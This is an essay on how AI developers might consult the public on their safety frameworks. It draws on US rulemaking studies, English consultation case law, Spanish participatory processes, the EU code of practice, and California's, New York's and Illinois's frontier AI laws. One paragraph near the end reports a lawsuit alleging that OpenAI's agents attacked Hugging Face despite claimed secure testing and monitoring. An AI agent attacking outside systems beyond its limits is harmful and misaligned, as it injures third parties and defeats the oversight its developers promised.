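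So a text can still change after it is adopted, but there are reasons to expect less from a developer. An agency that writes a follow-up rule may already have found something it wants to fix, and across all 77 rules only 40 percent had their text changed. The law also required Homeland Security to replace its temporary cargo rule with a final one by a deadline, so the department had to revisit it. Both of the examples that GAO described in detail reduced the cost of complying, which fits the EPA's greater willingness to weaken its rules. GAO warned that its results for the 123 rules do not generalise to others, and many of those rules were unusual. About 70 percent involved federal payments to the public, and in many cases a statute had dictated the content or left too little time for a proposal.

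### The formative stage in English law

English courts treat timing as a condition of lawful consultation. In *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), a case about a council's plans to close and merge schools, the High Court accepted that a public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give people enough information and time to respond, and consider their answers conscientiously. A public body may consult on its preferred option alone, as long as it could still be persuaded to drop it.

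In 2003 the British government promised "the fullest public consultation" before any decision to build new nuclear power stations. In 2006 it held a twelve-week consultation on energy policy in general, and that July it announced its support for new stations. Greenpeace took the government to court, and in February 2007 the High Court ruled that the process had been unfair and the decision unlawful. The consultation paper had contained no proposal on nuclear power and almost nothing of substance on its costs or on how to dispose of the waste. Important material on the costs appeared only after the consultation had closed.

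In one sense this consultation came early enough, since ministers had not announced a decision. The judge thought the consultation paper was perfectly adequate for identifying issues, but not as the full consultation the government had promised. Ministers asked general questions and then made their decision without ever giving the public a proposal to examine.

The court could not make ministers undecided by requiring them to consult again. Tony Blair, the prime minister, immediately said that the ruling would affect the consultation but not the policy. The government ran a second consultation later in 2007, with much more information and a stated preference for nuclear power, and approved new stations in January 2008. Blair's remark gave opponents good reason to think that no argument would have changed the decision, though ministers may have been right on the merits and an honest second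 look could have led them to the same answer.

### Whether people need a draft

Officials have a reasonable objection to consulting earlier. Several of the officials West interviewed said advance notices drew comments too unfocused to be very useful, because people had no specific proposal to respond to. They also thought they usually knew who would be affected and could contact those people directly. All of them believed compulsory advance notices would cause undue delay.

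Some comments probably do need a draft, since nobody can find a loophole in a threshold that hasn't been written. The claim that officials already know whom to ask is weaker, given how rarely the EPA heard from public-interest groups. People an agency has overlooked cannot correct its list of contacts if they don't know it is working on a rule.

An organisation can avoid much of the problem by asking questions early and publishing a draft later. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski found that agencies already used requests for information, listening sessions, focus groups and advisory committees before they had a proposal. They recommended these as additions to notice and comment, because different people can contribute useful things at different stages. Agencies can go further and let outsiders help write the text, a practice called negotiated rulemaking that Congress endorsed in 1990. The Congressional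 Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* lists support from those involved and less litigation among its potential benefits.

For a safety framework, an early consultation might ask what the company should do if it cannot build the required security in time and its competitors carry on. Anthropic faced this choice in its February rewrite, and outsiders could have discussed it without seeing the new policy. In a second round, specialists could check the draft's thresholds and look for gaps. Two rounds would be excessive for a small amendment, especially at a company that revises its policy every few weeks. Delay is a weaker reason for skipping a round on a major rewrite, and Karnofsky had been pushing for the February one for about a year.

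A consultation that opens early can still be unfair. Companies dominated the EPA's early contacts, and Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski warned that voluntary opportunities to take part tend to attract people who are already organised. They found that most early efforts were ad hoc, and recommended that agencies work out who is missing and approach those people directly.

### A prediction about late comments

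If comments become harder to accept as a decision becomes more settled, comments that a developer invites after adopting a framework should mostly lead to clarifications. To test this, researchers could collect the changes that developers attribute to outside comments and ask coders who don't know when the comments arrived to judge which changes are substantive. The prediction fails if substantive changes are as common after adoption as they are when outsiders comment on a draft. GAO's findings are already some evidence against it. A more cautious prediction is that late comments will seldom reverse a framework's main choice or add a burdensome requirement.

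Anthropic's version 3.1 is consistent with both versions of the prediction, since readers of the already adopted policy obtained clearer wording but not the return of the old pause commitment. Microsoft asked for comments before using its draft in training, so its revised code will provide a comparison, although it is a behaviour specification rather than a safety framework. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of timing from differences between the companies, their documents and the people who commented.

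## Whose comments change the text, and by how much

After a feedback round, a developer can usually point to something it changed. How much influence commenters had depends on what else they asked for, how much the accepted requests mattered, and what the developer would have done anyway. Political scientists have studied the same problem in government rulemaking since the 1990s. Some concluded that comments often change rules and others that comments rarely do, partly because the researchers counted different things.

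### How to measure influence

Researchers usually start by listing each distinct request once, however many people made it. They then compare the draft with the final text, record which requests the organisation granted, and code each change as one of wording or substance. Finally, they ask which of these changes would have happened without the consultation.

Suppose a developer publishes a draft safety framework and receives 60 distinct requests. Forty are about wording, such as defining a vague term, and 20 are about substance, such as lowering a capability threshold. The developer accepts 22 of the requests about wording and 2 of those about substance, but its staff had already planned one of the two substantive changes.

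| Measure (invented figures) | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All requests accepted | 24 of 60 | 40% |
| Wording requests accepted | 22 of 40 | 55% |
| Substantive requests accepted | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| Substantive requests accepted, leaving out the planned change | 1 of 20 | 5% |

The developer could announce that it had accepted 40% of requests, a critic could reply that the consultation had changed one rule, and both would be telling the truth. Neither figure shows whether the refused requests were good ideas. The rates also count all substantive changes equally, although a new duty to delay a dangerous model would matter far more than a new deadline for a report.

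The result also depends on what counts as one request. If a coder splits a refused request to lower three thresholds into three requests, the substantive rate drops from 10% to 9%. Shapiro (2013), in *When Will They Listen?*, had two research assistants code the same American rule and concluded from their disagreements that the instructions were too vague. With rewritten instructions, the assistants agreed about 90% of the time on a second rule.

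Working out whether the text would have changed without the comment is much harder. A company that submits a comment may also have spoken to officials privately, and a researcher who finds its request in the final text may credit the comment for a change that the conversation caused. This is a serious problem because formal comments and private conversations tend to go together. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019), a review of the research, reports that in one American state, the groups that both commented formally and talked to officials off the record seemed to be the most successful.

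Other people can also change a rule after the comment period. Yackee and a co-author studied contentious federal rules that attracted lobbying during the White House's final review. On average, 18% of a rule's content changed between the version the agency sent to the White House and the published version. Anyone who compared only the proposal with the final rule couldn't tell these changes from the agency's response to comments.

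Sometimes the commenters and the organisation are reacting to the same event. If thieves stole a model from one developer, commenters would ask its competitors for better security, but the competitors would probably have improved it even if no one had asked.

People also tailor their requests to what they think they can get. Suppose the commenters in the invented example had wanted ten bigger changes but didn't ask because they expected a refusal. Had they asked and been refused, the substantive rate would have been 2 in 30, or about 7%. A high acceptance rate may therefore mean only that the commenters were timid. The organisation can distort the figures too. Shapiro suggested that agencies may propose stricter rules than they want so they can retreat later and appear responsive.

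These problems mostly make comments look more powerful than they are, although the method also misses comments that persuade an agency to leave its text alone. *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord's study of public pressure campaigns, separates lobbying success (getting the result you wanted) from influence (causing that result). Nearly all the figures researchers have produced measure success.

### How often US agencies say yes

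The early studies were discouraging. *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (Golden, 1998) examined eleven rules from three agencies. According to Shapiro's summary, comments were unlikely to lead to significant changes, regardless of who sent them. Agencies did seem to make changes when commenters agreed that a particular one was needed. West's 2004 study of 42 rules found significant changes in 16 and fundamental changes in none, and could not establish that comments had caused the significant changes.

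Yackee reached a more positive conclusion in *Sweet-Talking the Fourth Branch* (2006), which covered 40 rules from four federal agencies and almost 1,500 comments. Coders read each comment along with the draft and final rules, and recorded whether the commenter wanted more or less regulation, which way the rule then moved, and whether the agency adopted the commenter's main requests. Rules tended to move in the direction the comments favoured, and specific recommendations from interest groups often appeared in the final text. Agencies were less responsive when Congress gave them clear instructions, presumably because they had less freedom to adjust the rule.

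That study covered only rules with a low political profile, and Shapiro wanted to know whether agencies treat comments differently when much more is at stake. He chose 12 rules with large economic effects, which had received an average of 1,126 comments. He and his assistants extracted 708 distinct issues from the agencies' published explanations. The table shows how often agencies agreed with critical comments, leaving out the few cases the assistants couldn't classify.

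| What commenters wanted | Issues | Agency agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A clarification | 149 | 54% |
| A less strict rule | 202 | 41% |
| A stricter rule | 268 | 35% |

Agencies agreed with 42% of these requests overall and with 38% of the substantive ones. This gap is much smaller than in the invented example, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that agencies accept only corrections to their wording. In about a tenth of the cases where they agreed, agencies changed nothing, because they thought the rule already covered the point or a statute prevented the change. The difference in agreement rates between requests for stricter rules and requests for looser ones was not statistically significant.

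The 38% warrants some caution because agencies wrote the explanations that the assistants coded and decided how to group the comments into issues. Shapiro also left out four rules with more than 2,500 comments each because coding them would have taken too long, and these may have been the most controversial. He also counted every substantive request equally, and suggested that agencies may look for requests they can grant without changing the core of a proposal.

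The pessimists and the optimists disagree less than they seem to, partly because West counted rules and Shapiro counted requests. If an agency grants 20 modest requests on one rule, Shapiro records 20 successes, but West might record a rule without significant changes. Shapiro cites Golden's study as evidence that comments rarely change regulations much, while *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* cites it among the evidence that they change regulations frequently. These claims can both be true, since changes can be frequent but small. That article also lists studies that found influence at the Federal Reserve, the EPA and the departments of Transportation and Labor, so the more positive results do not come from a single unusual agency.

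Agencies agreed with only 14% of objections that they lacked legal authority, compared with 29% of economic objections. Shapiro had expected the opposite, since an agency that ignores a good legal argument risks losing in court. But these commenters usually argued that all or most of the rule was invalid, which the agency had probably considered before publishing the proposal. An agency that accepted such an argument would withdraw the proposal, so the case would never appear in a sample of final rules. A comment telling an AI developer not to build such models at all is a similar objection and would probably get a similar response.

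### Why business does well

Yackee and Yackee (2006) used more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 to test whether agencies favour business. They found that business commenters, but not other commenters, had an important influence on final rules. Business influence also grew as businesses supplied a larger share of the comments.

Not every study has found that businesses have an advantage. Golden found none for any type of commenter, and a 2002 study of the Securities and Exchange Commission by Nixon and colleagues found little evidence that business had more influence than others. In a later study of 36 transport rules, Yackee found that businesses took part heavily and seemed to influence some rules without dominating the process. Yackee suggests that state and local governments may have counterbalanced businesses by giving officials other information. So businesses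 do have an advantage in some settings, but it probably depends on who else takes part.

Money seems to help commenters mainly by paying for expertise. The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen* describes research by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues on more than 260,000 comments about the financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Wealthier organisations commented more often, and agencies were more likely to use text from their comments in the final rules. Companies worth more than $10 billion used around 1,000 technical terms in their comments, while smaller companies used about 100. For every legal citation in a comment, about 14 more of its words appeared in the final rule.

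Matching text in this way lets researchers study far more comments than any team could read, but it measures influence crudely. An agency might copy a long definition that changes nothing, or reverse a provision by adding the word "not" at the suggestion of someone whose comment it otherwise ignored. It also cannot show whether the commenter got the idea from the agency in an earlier conversation.

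If expertise explains most of the advantage, an organisation could reduce it by paying for legal and technical help for poorer commenters, as Carpenter and colleagues suggest. This would help less if the advantage comes mainly from private access. Expertise and private access are hard to separate because the same companies tend to have both.

According to Grossmann in *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, Maraam Dwidar found that agencies were especially likely to change rules in response to coalitions of diverse organisations. But in Shapiro's sample, agencies were no more likely to agree with an issue raised by several commenters than with one raised by a single commenter. Officials may learn more when a bank and a consumer group request the same change than when ten banks do.

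### Thousands of identical letters

Advocacy groups often ask their supporters to send an agency the same short letter. *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2019) compared 720 of these campaigns with 417 comments that companies and organisations wrote themselves, all on 21 rules that the EPA proposed between 2012 and 2016. The EPA acknowledged about 80% of each kind in its published responses, but it referred to each organisation's comment 14 times on average and to each campaign only three times.

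The researchers also checked whether the EPA had made the changes people requested. They looked at five features of each rule, including which businesses and substances it covered, when it took effect, and what companies had to monitor and report. Organisations' requests matched the changes 42% of the time, compared with 26% for mass campaigns.

Even the 26% does not show that the campaigns achieved anything. In 18 of the 21 rules, the EPA tightened some parts and loosened others, so some requests would have matched by chance. Balla and colleagues published a larger version of the study in 2020, covering 1,049 campaigns on 22 rules. They found that the final rules generally did not follow commenters' requests, especially those from mass campaigns.

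Campaign letters averaged 223 words and mostly expressed support or opposition. One consumer group's comment on a power plant rule was 16 pages long and included data and specific recommendations, which are much more useful to an official who must justify a rule with evidence.

Judge-Lord thinks this comparison misunderstands the purpose of a campaign. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, has lawyers who write long technical comments and a digital team that organises short letters. Both work for the same result, so comparing them means comparing parts of one lobbying effort. The letters might give the lawyers' arguments more weight by showing officials how many people care.

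Judge-Lord therefore grouped commenters into coalitions, took a random sample of rules, and coded whether each coalition got what it wanted. There was still little evidence that campaigns directly improved a coalition's chances. Coalitions did better when more members of Congress supported them, and campaigns made members of Congress more likely to get involved. But members sided disproportionately with coalitions led by business, while public-interest groups ran most of the campaigns. Judge-Lord also warns that groups may decide whether to run a campaign based on how likely they think they are to win. If they save campaigns for the hardest fights, campaigns could appear to have no effect even if they help.

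### What Spanish towns did with residents' proposals

A changed document is of little use if nobody acts on it. In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2018) applied a stricter test by following residents' proposals until the local authority had carried out, altered or dropped them. They studied 39 consultations and other participatory processes in three Spanish regions between 2007 and 2011, and counted a proposal as a failure if the council accepted it but did nothing about it.

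Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith describe the difficulties of tracing what happened to 611 proposals from 25 municipalities. They used 162 interviews, official documents, press reports and participants' blogs. They dropped 40 proposals from the main analysis because important informants contradicted each other. Of the proposals with a reliable outcome, councils fully implemented 36%, partly implemented or modified about 32%, and rejected about 32%.

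This is a better record than many critics of consultation would expect. The authors warn that it may be too favourable, because the worst processes left no records and council staff supplied much of the information. Many of the proposals were also small. The pattern of which proposals succeeded is more interesting than the overall rate. The table gives their statistical model's predicted chance of full implementation in different circumstances.

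| Comparison | Chance in the first case | Chance in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians and officials both strongly supported the proposal, or did not | 46% | 17% |
| Low cost, or high cost | 49% | 24% |
| Outside funding available, or not | 49% | 31% |
| Compatible with existing practice, or a challenge to it | 42% | 26% |
| Participatory budgeting, or another kind of process | 51% | 30% |
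| Facilitators, good information and outside consultants all present, or none of them | 45% | 24% |

Councils mostly chose cheap proposals that they already liked. Font and colleagues call this cherry-picking, and think many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead without public demand. In the invented example, these are the changes the staff had already planned. The support figures may exaggerate the pattern, though. The researchers did their fieldwork in 2014, years after some of the processes, and officials may have remembered supporting a proposal because they had implemented it.

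Councils sometimes acted against their own preferences. The model predicts that they would fully implement 17% of the proposals they did not support, which is some of the best evidence that participation can have a real effect. The design of the process also mattered. In participatory budgeting, residents decide how to spend money that the council has already set aside, so the council has fewer chances to pick and choose afterwards. A town's wealth, population and number of earlier participatory processes made no significant difference.

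Officials can ignore citizens who ask for major changes to a settled deal, even when those citizens have had plenty of information and time to discuss it. *Public Participation in Policymaking* (Evans, Davies and Mutibwa, 2025) describes Assembly North, which academics and the Electoral Reform Society organised in England in 2015. Thirty-two randomly selected residents spent two weekends studying a plan to transfer powers from central government to South Yorkshire. They recommended significant tax-raising and law-making powers, well beyond the deal that local leaders had negotiated. The leaders neither replied nor adopted the recommendations, because the assembly was a pilot and they had no obligation to follow it.

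### Consultation in China

Chinese government bodies also publish draft laws and regulations for comment, although neither independent courts nor competitive elections force them to respond. They are therefore a useful comparison for companies that consult voluntarily. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Eagle and the Dragon* draws on a study of thousands of comments from hundreds of consultations by two Chinese government organisations. It found that China and the United States had similar procedures and levels of participation, but differed greatly in transparency and in who took part.

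So people will comment in large numbers even when nobody can force the government to respond. It is harder to tell whether their comments have any effect, because Chinese authorities have been better at publishing drafts than at disclosing the comments they receive. Without those comments, researchers can see that a text has changed but not whether anyone asked for the change.

Among 133 national laws that China enacted between 2008 and 2023, the text changed more between the bill and the final law when public concern was greater and when the Communist Party paid more attention to the issue. This is some evidence that officials respond to the public without legal pressure. But officials might also rewrite a bill without reading any comments, for example if a food scandal alarmed both the public and the party.

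### Drafting the EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is probably the closest parallel to a public consultation on a safety framework. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code gives them one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must write their own safety framework. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties also apply to developers that don't sign.

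Nearly 1,000 participants, including model developers, other businesses, academics and civil society groups, joined the opening meeting in September 2024. Independent experts led four working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November, December and March, took written comments on each, and finished the code in July 2025, so the comments arrived while the text was still at a formative stage.

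The European Commission also invited developers, but not most other participants, to separate workshops with the experts in charge of the drafting. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl argued that big technology companies had privileged access and used it to weaken the code.

The Commission said at the start of the process that it wanted developers' input on each round of drafting, in addition to their part in the general meetings, because the code was mainly addressed to them. This is a good reason to ask developers whether a test is practical or how long it takes, but a weaker reason to give them extra time with the drafters on how much risk the public should accept, since other people will bear much of that risk.

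The second draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks that companies might consider, a change that worried civil society groups. The final code names four risks that all signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also directs companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so the drafters restored part of what they had removed.

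Developers had an interest in a shorter compulsory list, but that doesn't prove the workshops produced it. The drafters may have decided for themselves that other parts of the AI Act dealt with discrimination better, or developers may have persuaded them through written comments that anyone could have sent. The complaint shows that access was unequal. To show how much that affected the text, a researcher would need to list what each group requested, in workshops and in writing, and compare success rates for requests of similar cost.

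Developers also had leverage that civil society groups would have lacked even with equal access to meetings. A voluntary code is of little use if the main companies refuse to sign it, and the drafters knew this throughout. Meta did refuse, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

### Which requests a developer is likely to accept

On this evidence, the requests most likely to succeed in a feedback round on a safety framework are specific, technical and easy to meet, and come from well-resourced people who already deal with the developer's staff. For example, a security company that works with the developer might point out that the framework's definition of an insider leaves out contractors, and supply a better one that the staff could adopt in an afternoon. A small charity that asks the developer to halve the level of risk at which it delays a release will probably fail, even if it has the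 better argument.

Requests to tighten limits should be the least successful. The American evidence is mixed, because the EPA favoured requests to weaken its rules on toxic air pollution but Shapiro found no significant difference across his 12 rules. However, an agency that tightens a rule mostly imposes the cost on others, whereas a developer that tightens its own framework bears the cost itself. The Spanish councils also bore the cost of the proposals they carried out, and they were about half as likely to carry out a proposal in full if it was expensive.

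Researchers could test this prediction by having coders rate each request, without knowing who sent it, on how specific it was, how much it would cost, and whether it would tighten or loosen a limit. The prediction is wrong if substantive requests to tighten limits succeed as often as other substantive requests, or if outsiders with no connection to the company succeed as often as insiders who make similar requests. Researchers would also need the refused requests. OpenAI published these after its Model Spec survey, but Anthropic's changelog omits them.

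## The duty to answer comments and who enforces it

An organisation can ignore a good argument unless someone can force the organisation to respond. In American and English public law, that person is usually a judge, and people affected by the decision can normally bring the case. People who comment on an AI developer's safety framework have no comparable right.

### How an American comment reaches a judge

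The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the law behind notice and comment, requires an agency to explain a final rule only with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. Courts created most of the duty to answer comments, using their power under the same law to set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions.

Suppose an agency proposes a limit on a chemical, and a toxicologist comments that the agency misread an important study. The comment goes into the record, along with the proposal and the evidence behind it. The agency must answer the comment if it is significant, which roughly means that, if correct, it would be a reason to change the rule. A letter that simply opposes the limit needs no individual reply.

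If the agency keeps the limit, a company or group that the rule harms can sue. The judges look at the record from when the agency acted, so government lawyers can't make up for a missing answer with one they thought of later. The judges ask whether the agency considered the important evidence and explained its choice rationally; they are not supposed to pick a better limit themselves. If the agency didn't do both, they can strike down the rule or send it back for more work.

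The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had scrapped a requirement for new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. The regulator explained that owners would probably detach the belts, but it did not explain why it hadn't required airbags instead. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this omission was arbitrary. In 1984 the government issued a new rule that phased in automatic protection, though the rule would have lapsed if enough states had made drivers wear seat belts. The Court had not ordered this policy, but the government adopted it after failing to defend its original decision.

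In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), commenters had warned the EPA that its plan to reduce smog drifting from 23 states might not make sense if some of those states dropped out. Five justices thought the agency had probably failed to answer this properly, and they blocked it from enforcing the plan against the challengers while the litigation continued. The four dissenters doubted that anyone had raised the objection clearly enough. An unanswered comment can therefore stop a major rule, which gives agencies a strong reason to read comments but also helps opponents who mainly want delay.

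### Information, time and open alternatives in England

English courts require more of a consultation than an early start. They also enforce the other *Gunning* requirements, on information, time and conscientious consideration.

*How to Succeed in the Senior Civil Service*, a guide for British officials, describes how the Department for Work and Pensions broke the rules on giving the public enough information and time. The department consulted for less than eight weeks on changes to the test of whether disabled people can work. It did not make clear that it would make voluntary activity compulsory and reduce many people's incomes. Ministers hurried because they wanted to count the savings in the 2023 Autumn Statement, but they did not tell the public this. Ellen Clifford, a disabled campaigner, challenged the consultation in court and won. The department argued that only a "tiny minority"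 had complained about the deadline, but the judge replied that the number of complaints does not settle whether a deadline is fair.

In *R (Moseley) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2014), the Supreme Court considered whether a public body must also tell people about options it has rejected. Central government had made councils responsible for helping poorer households with council tax and cut the funding by about a tenth. Haringey consulted residents on a scheme that passed the cut on to many claimants. The council implied in its documents that the shortfall made this unavoidable, although it could have raised council tax, spent less on other services or used its reserves.

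The Court held that the consultation was unlawful because Haringey should have mentioned these alternatives and briefly explained why it had rejected them. The ruling does not require every consultation to list every discarded option. Lord Reed relied mainly on the purpose of the statute that required Haringey to consult. That purpose was to let residents take part in the decision, which they could hardly do if they thought there was no choice. The Court did not order a new consultation, so Haringey kept its scheme.

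If the *Moseley* standard had applied to Anthropic's February rewrite, the company would have had to tell readers of the previews that it could keep its pause commitment until it needed the exception, and explain why it preferred not to. Karnofsky discussed that option publicly only when the new policy came out.

The duty to explain the final decision is lighter. English law has no general duty to give reasons. Where a specific duty applies, the reasons need cover only the "principal important controversial issues", a phrase the guide quotes from a House of Lords planning case. A council can meet this standard without answering each person who wrote to it.

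### Influence or longer explanations

An agency that fears a lawsuit can change its rule or write a better defence of it, and writing the defence is often less work. This is the main reason to doubt that a duty to answer comments gives commenters influence over the rule. The published replies might be the same whether or not officials considered the comments seriously.

Court rulings do sometimes change the outcome. In a 1990 study, Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott followed up cases that federal courts had sent back to agencies and found that the challengers eventually won major changes in about 40 percent of them. Many of these cases concerned individual decisions, not rules, and the challengers had picked disputes they thought worth the expense, so the figure isn't the chance that a typical commenter benefits from judicial review. Agencies do sometimes return with the same decision and a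 longer explanation, as Britain's second nuclear consultation and Haringey's surviving scheme show, but the figure is too high to treat that as the rule.

Most of the duty's effect probably occurs before anyone sues. To answer the toxicologist, someone at the agency has to reread the study, and may find that the toxicologist is right. In the 12 American rules Shapiro studied, agencies had to answer comments and agreed with 38% of the substantive ones, which fits this explanation. But his sample includes no agencies that were free to ignore comments, so it can't show how much of the 38% was due to the duty. GAO's study comes closer to a comparison, since agencies that invited comments only after issuing a rule published no response for about a third of those rules. But those rules were unusual in many other ways.

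A duty to consider comments also achieves little if nobody has the means to consider them. Macnamara, in *Many government consultations are more about meeting legal requirements than listening*, studied British departments through interviews, observation and analysis of the submissions they received. Departments concentrated on collecting submissions and often set aside little time or money for working out what people had said. Many had no software for analysing large amounts of text. They usually didn't acknowledge submissions, and they rarely reported back to the people who sent them, beyond posting a summary on the government's website.

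The health department's 2015 consultation on its yearly instructions to NHS England attracted 127,400 submissions, compared with about 300 for a usual consultation of this kind. About 114,000 came from a campaign by the group 38 Degrees, and another 12,500 were individual replies in people's own words. Staff sorted all of these by hand. Macnamara praised their work, but found more in the submissions with proper text analysis than they had. He concluded that legal requirements to consult often lead departments to meet the specified criteria and do little else.

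That is evidence against relying on legal duties alone, although Macnamara did not compare these departments with ones that had no such duty. Lack of capacity is a poor excuse for an AI developer, because its own models can group thousands of comments by subject in minutes. Its staff would still need to check the grouping and decide what to do about each point.

### Whether the duty slows everything down

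Many American legal scholars believe that judicial review has greatly slowed rulemaking, a claim known as the ossification thesis. As Thomas McGarity set it out in 1992, agencies can't predict which comment a judge will consider important, so they answer everything at length, take years over each rule, and avoid revising old ones. They may also turn to less formal tools. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that the car safety regulator, after losing in court, moved from writing standards to ordering recalls.

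Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the thesis in two studies. The first (2010) used records of a large number of federal rules and found that procedural requirements did not usually stop agencies from acting in reasonable time. The second (2012) examined the Interior Department's rules between 1950 and 1990. Courts became much more demanding during this period, so if the thesis were right, the department should have issued fewer rules and taken longer over them. They found only weak and mixed evidence that it did. The department kept issuing many rules, usually fairly quickly.

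Richard Pierce, an administrative law scholar, replied that most rules are routine and attract little opposition, so a large sample can hide long delays in the few that matter most. His criticism is reasonable, particularly for a department that issues many minor rules. Neither study can count rules that an agency never proposed because it wanted to avoid the process. The evidence therefore refutes the claim that a duty to answer comments halts rulemaking in general, but not the narrower claim that it delays the most contested rules.

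The narrower claim matters for AI developers, since a rewrite like Anthropic's would attract hundreds of objections. A developer may also need to tighten its rules within days if a model turns out to be dangerous. American agencies can skip the comment period when they have good cause, so a duty to answer doesn't have to prevent emergency changes.

### What the law requires of AI developers

None of the main laws on safety frameworks requires a developer to consult the public before changing its framework. Some require the developer to give reasons for the change, but not to address those reasons to commenters.

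| Law | Consultation on changes | Reasons for changes | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, for material changes | State Attorney General |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Yes, for material changes | State Attorney General |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No | Under the code, in a record available to the regulator | European Commission |
| Consumer-protection law | No | No, but statements must not mislead | Mainly public authorities |

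California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The developer can publish them after the change has taken effect, and it doesn't have to mention anyone's objections. The law does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill also set no particular standards for what developers disclose, so a one-paragraph justification might be enough.

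The law requires every developer of a frontier model to publish "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate with the frontier developer". This is the closest thing in the statute to a channel for comments. A developer could apparently comply by publishing an email address, even if it never replied to messages.

Developers also have some choice over which document the law applies to. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic relies on the framework to comply with SB 53, the law may not require it to justify changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

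New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to republish a materially changed framework with a justification, and bans materially misleading statements, according to the law firm Davis Polk. An amendment reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Act also gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's financial services department, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). New York agencies normally have to take public comments on their rules, so outsiders may get a formal say on the office's regulations but not on the frameworks themselves.

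Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, with stronger verification. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must also publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But private individuals cannot sue under the law, and an auditor checking compliance has no reason to ask whether the developer listened to critics.

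The drafters of the EU's code of practice consulted widely, but the code does not require signatories to do so when they revise their own frameworks. It asks them to record how and why they changed a framework and to give the Commission's AI Office access to it. The public may see only a summary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasted this with California, where developers must disclose information on their websites. The AI Office can question a weak explanation privately and with more expertise than most readers have, but a commenter might never learn that it did.

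Consumer-protection law applies to what companies tell people. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws over the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while failing to follow its own policies. The court has yet to rule. If the state wins, developers will have to describe their safeguards more carefully. By the same logic, a company could be held liable for claiming to have considered every comment when its staff had read none, but probably not for inviting comments and then saying nothing about them.

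### Enforcing promises that developers write themselves

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, which must describe how the developer approaches "revisiting and updating" it. A developer that promised in its framework to consult outsiders and publish a reasoned response could therefore face a penalty for breaking that promise. But commenters couldn't go to court themselves, because only the Attorney General can seek penalties under the law.

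Outsiders have already tried to use the law by complaining publicly. In February 2026 the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without following its own safety commitments (Fortune, 2026). In September it alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In both cases the group could point to specific commitments, which it could not have done if OpenAI had only said that it might publish assessments where appropriate.

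This gives developers a reason to promise less. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends the approach behind SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. It argues that companies hold much of the expertise and that the law can generate evidence for later policy. But checking works only if the claims are specific enough that they could turn out to be false.

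*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines how definite companies' commitments were before SB 53 took effect. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. "We will" scored higher than "we may". One researcher made the first assessment of most criteria, another assessed governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

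| Area | Median | Highest company score | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it adopted the strongest commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. The gap is widest for governance, where companies could copy established practices from banking and aviation. The scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately demanding, and they measure published commitments, not conduct. SaferAI had helped G42, which got the third-highest score, write its framework. Anthropic's score is for its policy before the February rewrite.

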